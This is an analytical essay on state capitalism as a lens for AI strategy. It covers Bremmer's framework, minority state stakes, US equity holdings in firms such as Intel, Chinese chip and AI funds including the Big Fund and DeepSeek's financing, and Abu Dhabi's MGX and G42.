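# State capitalism as a frame for Chinese and Gulf AI strategies

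## What state capitalism means and which countries it describes

State capitalism is a system in which the state plays a leading role in the economy and uses markets, firms and funds for political ends. A state-capitalist government allows private companies and share trading, but it also owns companies, lends to others on easy terms and runs investment funds. It expects its holdings to serve its rulers as well as earn a return. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the term to China, where public funds buy stakes in chip makers, and to the Persian Gulf's oil monarchies, whose state investors have put money into AI companies and data centres. It has been less clear which countries the term excludes since 2025, when the US government began buying shares in companies too.

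The current meaning of "state capitalism" comes mostly from Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who heads the political-risk firm Eurasia Group. Marxists used the phrase long before him. According to Carnegie Council's *Book Review* (2010), Bremmer traces it to an 1896 speech by Wilhelm Liebknecht, a founder of Germany's Social Democratic Party, who used it to attack "state socialism". Lenin later used it approvingly to describe a stage on the way to socialism. Left-wing critics of the Soviet Union then used it to criticize the Soviet state, which in their view had simply taken the employer's place.

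### Bremmer's definition and his four instruments

Bremmer set out the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2009 and in a 2010 book, *The End of the Free Market*. *El capitalismo de Estado llega a la mayoría de edad* (Bremmer, 2009), the Spanish printing of the article, defines state capitalism as a system in which the state is the main player in the economy and uses markets chiefly for political purposes. Bremmer is blunter about motive in the book, writing in an extract published by Institutional Investor that such governments want above all to strengthen the state and keep its leaders in office, rather than to maximise growth. The rulers he has in mind, especially China's and Russia's, had seen command economies fail but feared that a market left to itself would enrich people who could then challenge them. They therefore kept the market but made the state a participant in it.

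They do this with four kinds of institution. National oil companies are the largest. When Bremmer wrote, governments owned all thirteen of the biggest oil companies by reserves, and private multinationals held about 3% of the world's reserves. State-owned enterprises, which a government owns or controls through its shares, play a similar role in shipping, electricity, telecommunications and arms. National champions are companies that a government backs to lead a strategic industry. Bremmer is most interested in the privately owned ones, which depend on official credit, contracts and subsidies and use that support to take over smaller rivals. The Chinese examples in the 2009 article include Huawei and Lenovo.

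The last instrument, the sovereign wealth fund, pays for much of the rest. It is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil and gas income or foreign reserves. Bremmer says governments like such funds because surplus export earnings let them finance their champions without printing money, which causes inflation, or drawing on the budget, which risks a deficit when the economy weakens. The funds can also buy foreign companies as well as domestic ones.

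Bremmer's main example for the claim that politics drives the decisions is Chinese oil. Beijing sent its oil companies abroad to secure long-term supply. State finance let them pay suppliers above-market rates, and where that was not enough, the government could offer the supplier country a loan. A private company answerable to its shareholders would find this hard to match. But Bremmer also says that the Communist Party needs prosperity to stay in power, and a growing economy needs oil, so the same purchase serves both growth and political survival. An observer can tell the two motives apart only when they would lead to different decisions. In AI they often won't, because a state fund that buys into a successful AI company gets both a financial return and a useful relationship.

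Using these instruments does not by itself make a country state capitalist. Norway has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, but Bremmer does not count it as state capitalist because the fund is open about what it does. The Carnegie Council quotes the line "It's not the tools that count; it's how they're used," although Bremmer adds that countries with all four instruments tend to qualify. According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, he separates state capitalism from interventions such as the 2008 bank rescues by how long they are meant to last. A free-market government steps in temporarily to repair a broken economy, whereas a state capitalist one intervenes as a "strategic long-term policy choice". This distinction is important for the American case below.

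### Owning most of a company, or only some of it

Bremmer's scheme barely addresses how much of a company a state needs to own, which is the subject of *Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2012). The paper counts as state capitalism any widespread government influence on the economy, whether through majority or minority shareholdings or through cheap credit and other privileges for private firms. It distinguishes between the state as majority owner, which appoints the board and the managers, and the state as minority investor, which holds a smaller stake, perhaps through a development bank, a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, and leaves private managers in charge.

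Minority stakes were already common in rich countries. In data the two economists compiled for 2005, governments in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, held only minority stakes in about a quarter of the companies in which they owned shares. In Germany, the figure was 20 of 37 companies.

A government can control a company through minority stakes. Suppose a mining company has 100 voting shares. A state development bank holds 20 of them, and two pension funds whose managers depend on the government hold 17 and 15. No public body owns even a quarter of the company, but if the three shareholders vote together, they have a majority of 52 votes.

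The Brazilian mining giant Vale was a similar case. Brazil partly privatised it in 1997, and most investors took it for a private company. They were confused when President Lula publicly pressed it in 2009 to invest in local steel mills and buy Brazilian ships, but the state development bank and the pension funds of state companies together held more than half of the controlling shares. After two years of pressure the private shareholders gave way, and in April 2011 the board dismissed the chief executive. Some governments keep a more direct means of control, the "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions whatever the size of the stake.

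Musacchio and Lazzarini also do not assume that the state's motive is always political in Bremmer's sense. A state may invest because private lenders will not finance a large project that takes many years to pay off, or because a factory is worth building only if someone else builds the railway. It may also invest to reward friends, and a company that knows the treasury will cover its losses has less reason to avoid them. Which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question, and at least one study contradicts the pessimistic view. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio followed listed Brazilian firms and found that minority stakes held through the development bank raised their return on assets. The study covers only one country and one bank, but it suggests that the effects of a small state stake are not simply a weaker version of the effects of state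 ownership.

### Does the label cover too much?

Bremmer's list includes China, Russia, the Gulf monarchies, Angola, Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and Venezuela. It also includes emerging markets with a half-hearted commitment to free markets, among them Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. The Hoover Institution's reviewer, who otherwise liked the book, thought it perhaps spent too much time sorting countries, since some were not very state capitalist and others did not matter much. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were the countries that made the model important.

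Shortening the list could fix that. Ilias Alami, a political economist at Cambridge, and Adam Dixon object more fundamentally in their book *The Spectre of State Capitalism*, arguing that there should be no list at all. In *State Capitalist Mutations Under Trump 2.0*, Alami summarises their argument that states on every continent and under every kind of regime have become shareholders and investors over the past two decades. Alami and Dixon attribute this to changes in the world economy, including industrial overcapacity and sharper competition over technology. They argue that rivalry then speeds it up, because governments copy what seems to work elsewhere and try to outbid one another, as they have with subsidies for green industry. On this view, state capitalism is a worldwide process, and people who treat it as a type of authoritarian country from the East or South are describing only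 part of it.

Evans points out in *The Spectre of State Capitalism by Ilias Alami and Adam D Dixon* that Alami and Dixon accept that "all capitalism is state capitalism to some extent". If so, we learn almost nothing about China by calling it state capitalist. The remaining claim is about change over time, and it is of some use for AI because we can check it against dates. China set up its Big Fund, the central government's main vehicle for buying stakes in chip companies, in 2014. Washington bought a stake in Intel eleven years later. This sequence is consistent with the US imitating China, but it hardly proves it.

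### The United States as a test case

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for about $8.9 billion. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and was about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Congress never voted to buy most of the government's stakes. It voted for grants, which then became stock, as amklepto explains in *Weekly Update Aug 10 2026* (2026).

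The holdings multiplied quickly. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) counted 12 companies early in the year. By July, Roytburg (2026) counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, and on 1 December CBS News reported stakes in 41 businesses in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The counts differ partly because no agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The government may next take a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. White House officials have urged serious consideration of the idea, but President Trump had not yet raised it with the company at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

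In June 2026, Trump said that the US government might also take stakes in AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, remarked on how close this brought the president to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, report that OpenAI itself proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. Anthropic was staying out of the scheme in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

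By Bremmer's test of duration, the United States now looks like a state capitalist country. Washington took over industries in the Second World War and bought stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008, but FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) describes those interventions as temporary responses to emergencies and the government's new stakes as something closer to an investment portfolio. The Cato Institute calls the new stakes "permanent and direct". Bremmer has reached much the same conclusion on motive. In Eurasia Group's 2026 risk report, Bremmer and Cliff Kupchan call this the most economically interventionist administration since the New Deal. They write that the Biden administration also backed chosen industries but confined itself to strategic ones. They find no such limit under Trump, whose state capitalism they call "personal and transactional". Companies close to the president get better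 treatment on mergers and tariff exemptions, so other companies learn to seek close ties with him.

The United States fails the part of the definition about the size of the state's role, because federal stakes of some $30 billion do not make Washington the leading actor in the American economy. In China around 2010, by Musacchio and Lazzarini's figures, state-owned enterprises produced about 30% of output outside finance, and companies with state shareholders made up 70% of the stock market's value. Those figures are old, but federal stakes in 41 companies could not close the gap. The United States fits the minority-investor half of Musacchio and Lazzarini's scheme, and it also relies heavily on instruments that involve no shares. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, gives more weight to export controls and tariffs, which the government has used to extract payments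 from firms including Apple and Nvidia.

Alami has since proposed a name for the wider pattern in *Imperial State Capitalism*, published in September 2026. The title phrase describes two developments that are combining: governments everywhere are returning to state ownership, and great powers are rearranging their hold over other countries. Each reinforces the other and makes it less stable. The American examples include a claim on Ukraine's mineral, oil and gas revenues in return for military support, and minerals deals in Congo, Zambia and Kazakhstan. US state money is now invested in some of the same mines as Chinese and Gulf money, and competes with it. Alami's concept adds to Bremmer's by considering the weaker party in the deal. It is more useful for showing what the US, China and the Gulf states have in common than for distinguishing between them.

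In *State Capitalism*, Kurlantzick proposes looking beyond the amount of state control to the political system around it, and separates democratic state capitalists such as Brazil and India from authoritarian ones. That distinction could still set China and the Gulf apart from the United States if Washington went on buying stakes in companies. The American case strains it somewhat, because a government that publishes no list of its holdings is not obviously more transparent than a Gulf fund. Still, American voters can replace the people who manage the stakes, and courts can rule on deals whose legal basis is largely untested. A company can also stay out of a proposed share scheme, as Anthropic was doing in June, even if Bremmer and Kupchan are right that resisting has consequences. In China, the ruling party's authority extends to companies in which the state owns nothing, which is why some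 scholars prefer the term "party-state capitalism". In the Gulf monarchies, rulers can use oil and gas income instead of asking taxpayers for the money.

Regime type aside, the United States also differs from China and the Gulf states in that it controls the supply of the most advanced AI chips. Selling these chips to a buyer in China or the Gulf may require an export licence, which is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods abroad. Washington can therefore influence a data centre in Abu Dhabi without owning a share of it, while Abu Dhabi has no comparable influence over a data centre in Texas.

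### Why ownership matters for power over AI

Arguments about who will control AI often focus on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Owners may be able to decide which developers can use a data centre, which customers a chip maker favours, and whether an AI company withholds, changes or switches off a model. Alami writes that governments from East Asia to Western Europe now use shareholdings to protect companies at key points in AI supply chains, such as national cloud platforms and very large data centres.

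How much control a government may have over a company depends on the rights attached to its shares, and the size of the stake is a poor guide to those rights. Washington's 9.9% of Intel is a passive holding. According to *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, Intel's filings show that the government has no board seat or extra access to information and must vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, the government holds a single golden share that lets the president block company decisions, a power its $41 billion Intel stake doesn't provide. By the same reasoning, 5% of OpenAI with no special rights attached would entitle the public to part of the profits but give the government very little say over the models.

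Owning shares in companies at home adds less to a state's power than it seems to, because the state can already command those companies by law. It has no such authority over companies abroad, where buying shares is one of the few ways it can influence them. But the host government can still restrict the investment or deny the investor chips.

State ownership alone therefore explains little about a country's AI strategy. It is more useful to ask where the money comes from, who decides how it is used, what the state gets in return, and what the money cannot buy. The US government funded its Intel stake by converting grants, while a fund that depends on oil income or local government budgets will face different pressures. In Washington, several departments hold the stakes, and the president brokers some deals in person. A state may get a profit, a supply of chips, a domestic industry or a veto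 in return. The last question is the hardest for China and the Gulf states, which can afford Nvidia's best chips many times over but cannot secure them with money alone.

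## China: state funds, party control and private AI companies

China's state funding for AI comes from finance ministry borrowing, deposits at state banks, premiums at state insurers and land sales by cities, rather than from oil wealth. The money usually passes through one or more funds before reaching a company, so it can be hard to tell who decided to spend it, or even whether it still counts as public.

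### From the finance ministry to a company

The ministry begins by keeping the state's financial institutions well capitalised. The government's 2026 work report proposed issuing 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in special bonds for the largest state-owned banks, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese banks plan A-share placements to boost core capital* (2026). In September the ministry promised further sums to the Export-Import Bank of China and several insurers. Capital rules let a bank lend more when it has more capital, and banks and insurers also invest in the funds that buy shares in chip companies.

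The Big Fund is the largest of these funds for chips. Its first phase raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its second about 204 billion in 2019. The third phase, established in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. All 19 of its investors are state-owned, according to Caixin (2024). TechNode (2024) puts the finance ministry's share at 17.4%, which comes to 60 billion yuan, and the China Development Bank investment arm's at 10.5%. The six biggest state-owned commercial banks pledged 114 billion yuan (MNI, *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit*, 2024), which is a third of the total and nearly twice the ministry's contribution.

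The Big Fund's first two phases paid mainly for chip factories. The third concentrates on chipmaking equipment and materials, computing chips and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). The older phases have started selling their investments. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes a series of sales of listed chip shares early in the year.

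China has a central fund dedicated to AI, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The Big Fund's third phase is one of its investors. Two months later, the head of the state planning agency announced a national venture fund that he hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. That figure was a target for all investors combined, not money the government had set aside.

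Provinces and cities run most of the guidance funds, which are supposed to use public money to attract other investors and steer them to chosen industries. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, counted 1,863 central and local government venture funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. These funds are typically partnerships in which a government agency, as general partner, makes the investment decisions and can veto deals, while limited partners contribute money. Officials call the limited partners' money "social capital", but it frequently comes from state-owned enterprises and state banks. The agency's own share comes from taxes and land sales.

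Many guidance funds then invest in other funds. By value, 73% of the government investment that Beraja and colleagues traced went through such intermediaries. Shanghai has three large funds of funds with a total of 89 billion yuan, according to the law firm Zhong Lun. In Wuhan, the Optics Valley technology district aims to use 18 billion yuan of parent funds to build a network of funds worth more than 100 billion yuan by 2030, TrendForce reports. Most of the money in that network would come from investors other than the Wuhan government.

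State insurers can also bypass the chain. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund, of which it would supply 4.999 billion (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). The company told its shareholders that the fund would support national strategies. That same week, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal ran commentaries on three consecutive days calling for "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). The company's statement and the commentaries are unusually clear evidence of the political motive Bremmer describes.

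### Two deals from 2026

In June 2026 a group led by CXMT, China's leading memory chip maker, set up a 3.91 billion yuan private equity fund in Shanghai. The shareholdings below come from Cao (2026), *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*. Cao's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, one of the investors, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* gives the same figures.

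| Shareholder | Share | State, private or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, through a subsidiary | 30% | Mixed: its backers include the Big Fund and the city of Hefei |
| Dongguan Trust | 29.4% | State: the city of Dongguan controls it |
| SSCI Leading Fund | 20% | State: one of Shanghai's three funds of funds |
| Alibaba, through an affiliate | 10.2% | Private |
| AMEC, a maker of chipmaking tools | 7.7% | Mixed: state investors hold large minority stakes |
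| Others | 2.7% | Not named |

The two state investors hold 49.4%. Adding CXMT brings the figure to 79.4%, and adding AMEC brings it to 87.1%. Dongguan's share may not all be public money, because a trust company also invests its clients' money. Whether this is a state fund depends on how one classifies CXMT, which has large state shareholders but also competes for customers and sells shares to the public. Chip companies also have ordinary business reasons to join such funds. TrendForce says the funds let them support their suppliers with other people's money and less risk to their own balance sheets.

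The second deal gave the Big Fund a larger stake in SMIC, China's biggest contract chip manufacturer. SMIC owned 51% of SMNC, a subsidiary with factories in Beijing, and five investors including the Big Fund owned the rest. In June 2026 SMIC issued the five investors 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, in return for their 49%. Cao (2026) reports that this made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder.

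The Big Fund swapped its stake in SMNC, a SMIC subsidiary, for shares in SMIC itself. SMIC paid no cash for the stake and no longer has to share SMNC's profits with outside investors. The Big Fund now has listed shares that it can eventually sell, which matters because it has begun cashing in its early holdings. The swap is fairly conventional corporate finance, except that the state had helped pay for the factories years earlier and kept its stake until the swap.

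### Control without a majority

In the law article *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that the state has less control over state-owned enterprises than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private companies. Managers of large state enterprises have political connections and can lobby the officials who supervise them. Private companies need licences, credit and official goodwill to grow. Milhaupt and Zheng found that at 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controller was a current or former member of a party or state body, such as a people's congress.

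The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai call China's system party-state capitalism. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), they point to the revival of party organisations inside private and foreign firms, the spread of state capital beyond state-owned enterprises, and the political conformity that Beijing expects of foreign companies.

Party committees are the most common channel of party influence. The party's rules call for an organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Its role in private firms is less clearly defined, and the existence of a committee doesn't prove that it decides anything.

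Golden shares give the state more definite influence. In 2021 an entity linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. One director cannot outvote two, so these stakes are formally weaker than Washington's golden share in U.S. Steel, which carries a veto. But the director hears about plans early, and the other two know which regulator is behind the appointment.

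The state can buy from AI companies and regulate them without owning shares. Beraja and colleagues estimate that Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year. Developers must register public chatbots with the authorities before launch. Regulators can also give orders that an investor with a 10% stake could not. In September 2025, the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times.

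If the theory of party-state capitalism assumes that the party can command every company, then anything a company does confirms the theory, including things it would have done anyway. The theory is most useful where a company's interests differ from the party's, but AI developers and Beijing have both wanted much the same thing, which is to have strong Chinese models soon.

### How much of Chinese AI is the state's?

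DeepSeek is the best evidence against treating Chinese AI as a state project. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research from the fund's profits. DeepSeek was famous worldwide by January 2025 but first took outside money in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan. Liang supplied some 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the national AI fund just under 1 billion, according to 郑 (2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*) read the round as strengthening Liang's hold on the company.

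Unusually, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and give up their votes. Only the national AI fund was exempt, although it had invested about a tenth as much as Tencent. One would expect this exemption from Milhaupt and Zheng's argument.

State investors provided 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan by late October, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their share of the two rounds combined was about 19%. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, was among the largest contributors to the second round, with about 7.7%, compared with 9.6% each for Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. But all the second-round investors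 together hold only 17.3% of DeepSeek. State investors' share of that is a little under 5% of the company, and 郑 reports that these holdings again carry no votes.

Other developers have a different mix of owners. City-owned investment companies from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu in March 2025, before it listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba, Moonshot's most prominent early backer, had paid about $800 million for about 36% of the company by March 2024.

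Private companies also pay for much of China's compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did not need a guidance fund to finance their spending. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than the capital of the Big Fund's third phase. Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan in 2024, and ByteDance planned about 160 billion for 2026, according to the Financial Times.

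The claim that the Chinese state now supplies nearly all the country's venture money is based on a figure for committed capital, which is the money investors have promised to put into funds. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing the data firm Zerone, that state-affiliated investors provided more than 90% of committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. This figure excludes what Alibaba spends from its own revenue on data centres, and would exclude Liang's 20 billion yuan. "State-affiliated" is also a broad category that could include a bank or a telephone company looking for a return.

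The state's share can also rise when private investors commit less, even if the state commits no more. If state investors commit 79 yuan and private investors 21, the state's share is 79%. If private commitments then fall to 8 yuan, it rises above 90%. Chen describes a retreat by Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth as well as an expansion of the government's own role, so both have probably contributed to the state's larger share.

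State investors also don't always control what they fund. A government agency chooses the investments when it is a fund's general partner, but when a state bank is a limited partner in a privately managed fund, the private manager chooses them. In DeepSeek's second round, the state investors could not even vote. The 90% figure is good evidence that a Chinese start-up seeking money from funds will probably receive some public money, but weak evidence about who decides what the start-up builds.

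State funds have concentrated on chip manufacturing, which needs huge sums and many years, while hedge funds and internet companies have financed the leading models. The model developers need domestic chips, and the chip makers need customers, so they depend on each other. The chip makers SMIC and CXMT both invested in DeepSeek's second funding round, which suggests that this rough division of labour is becoming less clear.

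### Has the money worked?

Beraja and colleagues have produced the best study of state investment in Chinese AI. They combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company registry, traced government money through up to four layers of funds, and matched over 90% of it to particular firms. AI firms received 23% of the total, or roughly $210 billion, under a broad definition that covers 1.4 million registered companies.

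Government funds were more willing than private ones to back AI firms in poorer regions and firms that had produced little software. Those firms then increased their software output faster than firms with private backing. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private money, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund, which suggests they were responding to the government's choice as well as the money.

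These comparisons are not experimental, so a firm may have grown because a government fund backed it, or the fund may have picked a firm that was about to grow. The number of software products doesn't measure demand for them, and the databases may overrepresent successful deals. The Stanford summary adds that it remains unclear whether the innovation justified the expense.

The International Monetary Fund paper *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimated that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land across the whole economy totalled about 4% of GDP a year, based on listed companies' accounts and land records. It also used an economic model to estimate that such policies lowered productivity by about 1.2% by pushing labour and capital into the wrong places. Subsidies tended to cause overproduction, while trade and regulatory barriers held production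 back.

A 2026 study of firms between 2009 and 2020, presented in VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?*, found that preferential credit could raise productivity because Chinese banks were already misallocating capital. That result is compatible with the finding that steering credit makes China poorer if some policy tools work better than others. Local copying seems to be among the worst tools. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies* reports that firms had lower revenue, profit and productivity in cities that imitated others' policies. None of this research isolates AI or estimates the value of having chips that Washington can't cut off, which is what Beijing is paying for.

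Some of the money was misused. Fortune (2024) mentions failures and corruption scandals in China's earlier efforts to build up its chip industry. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, who had headed the firm that managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, whose companies had received Big Fund money, got a suspended death sentence in 2025 for offences that included embezzlement. A guidance fund gives officials a reason to care whether a company succeeds, as Beraja and colleagues note, but officials' close ties to the company also give them opportunities to enrich themselves.

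### What the money has not bought

SMIC still cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. SMIC uses an older type of machine instead, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips at the most advanced level. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

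Nvidia's chips reach China, but they are much more expensive there. During the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what it costs in most countries, according to 智东西. The price increase was one reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round. At 19 million yuan each, the full 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 5,500 servers, which a foreign competitor could buy for less than a fifth of the money. The purchases also show a limit to party control, because Beijing wants its developers to use Chinese chips and DeepSeek, one of the most important, still buys American ones.

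Chinese developers used to be able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot completely loses access to chips abroad, it expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Buying the data centres would not avoid the licence requirement, because it depends on who uses the chips.

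## Abu Dhabi: MGX, G42 and the supply of American chips

Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its money for AI comes mainly from oil, through funds that have invested export surpluses for decades. Members of the ruling Al Nahyan family decide how to spend the money. The most important of them in AI is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

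### What the state owns and what the family owns

Tahnoon set up the AI company G42 in 2018 and chairs it. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, Alexander (2026) describes how G42 built language models and data centres until AI needed more capital than a private company could supply. G42 then founded the investment company MGX with Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. Tahnoon also chairs MGX.

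| Organisation | What it does | Owners | State-owned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Invests the emirate's wealth | Government of Abu Dhabi | Yes |
| G42 | AI models, cloud services, data centres | Tahnoon controls it; Mubadala, Microsoft and the US investment firm Silver Lake have bought shares | Partly |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies, chips and data centres | Mubadala and G42 founded it | Partly |
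| Khazna | Runs most of the UAE's data centres | G42 and MGX | Indirectly |

Writers disagree about whether G42 is private or state-owned. Alexander treats it as a private company, while Colin Powers, in Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), calls both G42 and MGX "predominantly state-owned". Outsiders can't settle the question because G42 doesn't publish a full list of its shareholders. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 a "national AI champion", which is probably the best description because it leaves the ownership open.

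Even a share register would not remove the difficulty, because the same people hold public office and private fortunes. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, writes that three Gulf ruling families control about $3.5 trillion of sovereign wealth. The money is public, but the families direct it. When G42 gave up its shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, they went to Lunate, an investment firm that Powers describes in one place as state-owned and in another as Tahnoon's. Whether the emirate or the sheikh owns such a firm determines who keeps the profits, but has much less effect on who makes the decisions.

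### Profit and politics at MGX

MGX is a hard case for Bremmer's claim that politics comes before profit, because much of what it does looks like ordinary fund management.

MGX closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion above target. The investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026). They included pension funds and Gulf sovereign wealth funds, and Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale, according to *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜). MGX owes the pension funds a return, which ought to limit what it can spend on prestige or diplomacy. The strength of that limit depends on how much of the $49 billion came from outside Abu Dhabi, which MGX hasn't published.

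MGX invested in three rival AI developers in the first three months of 2026. It joined a $20 billion round for xAI in January, co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February and co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Backing all three would make sense for an investor who wanted returns from the whole industry, but also for a government that wanted to be on good terms with whichever company came out ahead. A government trying to build up a single champion would be unlikely to do it.

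An MGX spokesperson put the gain on its unsold Anthropic shares at about $20 billion, based on the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Five days later the shares fell below their $83 offer price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 4 December they reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 in early trading (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

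MGX hasn't said how many shares it owns, but a $20 billion gain at $97.17 a share would require at least about 206 million, even if they had cost nothing. Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds at least $206 million to its gain. If MGX has sold no shares, its gain was at least $23.5 billion at $114.44 and at most about $17 billion at $83.

MGX's gain doesn't show what its motives were, because a political investor would have made the same money. The rights attached to its shares would be better evidence. A say over where a company builds data centres or which governments it serves would be hard to explain on financial grounds. A seat alone would prove little, since venture capitalists often take board seats too. MGX has no publicly known board seat at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and its voting rights in those companies are not public. It has a board seat at TikTok's US business, where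 it owns 15%. When Mubadala bought $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024, CNBC reported that they carried no votes.

Investors without voting rights can still influence a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once objected on ethical grounds to taking money from undemocratic governments. In a 2025 memo to staff he changed course and wrote that without Gulf capital "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier", as Alexander quotes it. Wired, which obtained the memo, reported that Amodei wanted purely financial investors but conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give them some soft power. He also restated Anthropic's opposition to large AI training centres in the Middle East. If Anthropic dropped that opposition now that MGX is a large shareholder, that would suggest Amodei's worry was justified.

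OpenAI has closer dealings with Abu Dhabi. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company signed agreements with the emirate's government, investment funds and energy companies in November 2026, while Gulf funds were discussing a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Abu Dhabi is also a large customer, so OpenAI had reason to sign regardless of who its shareholders were.

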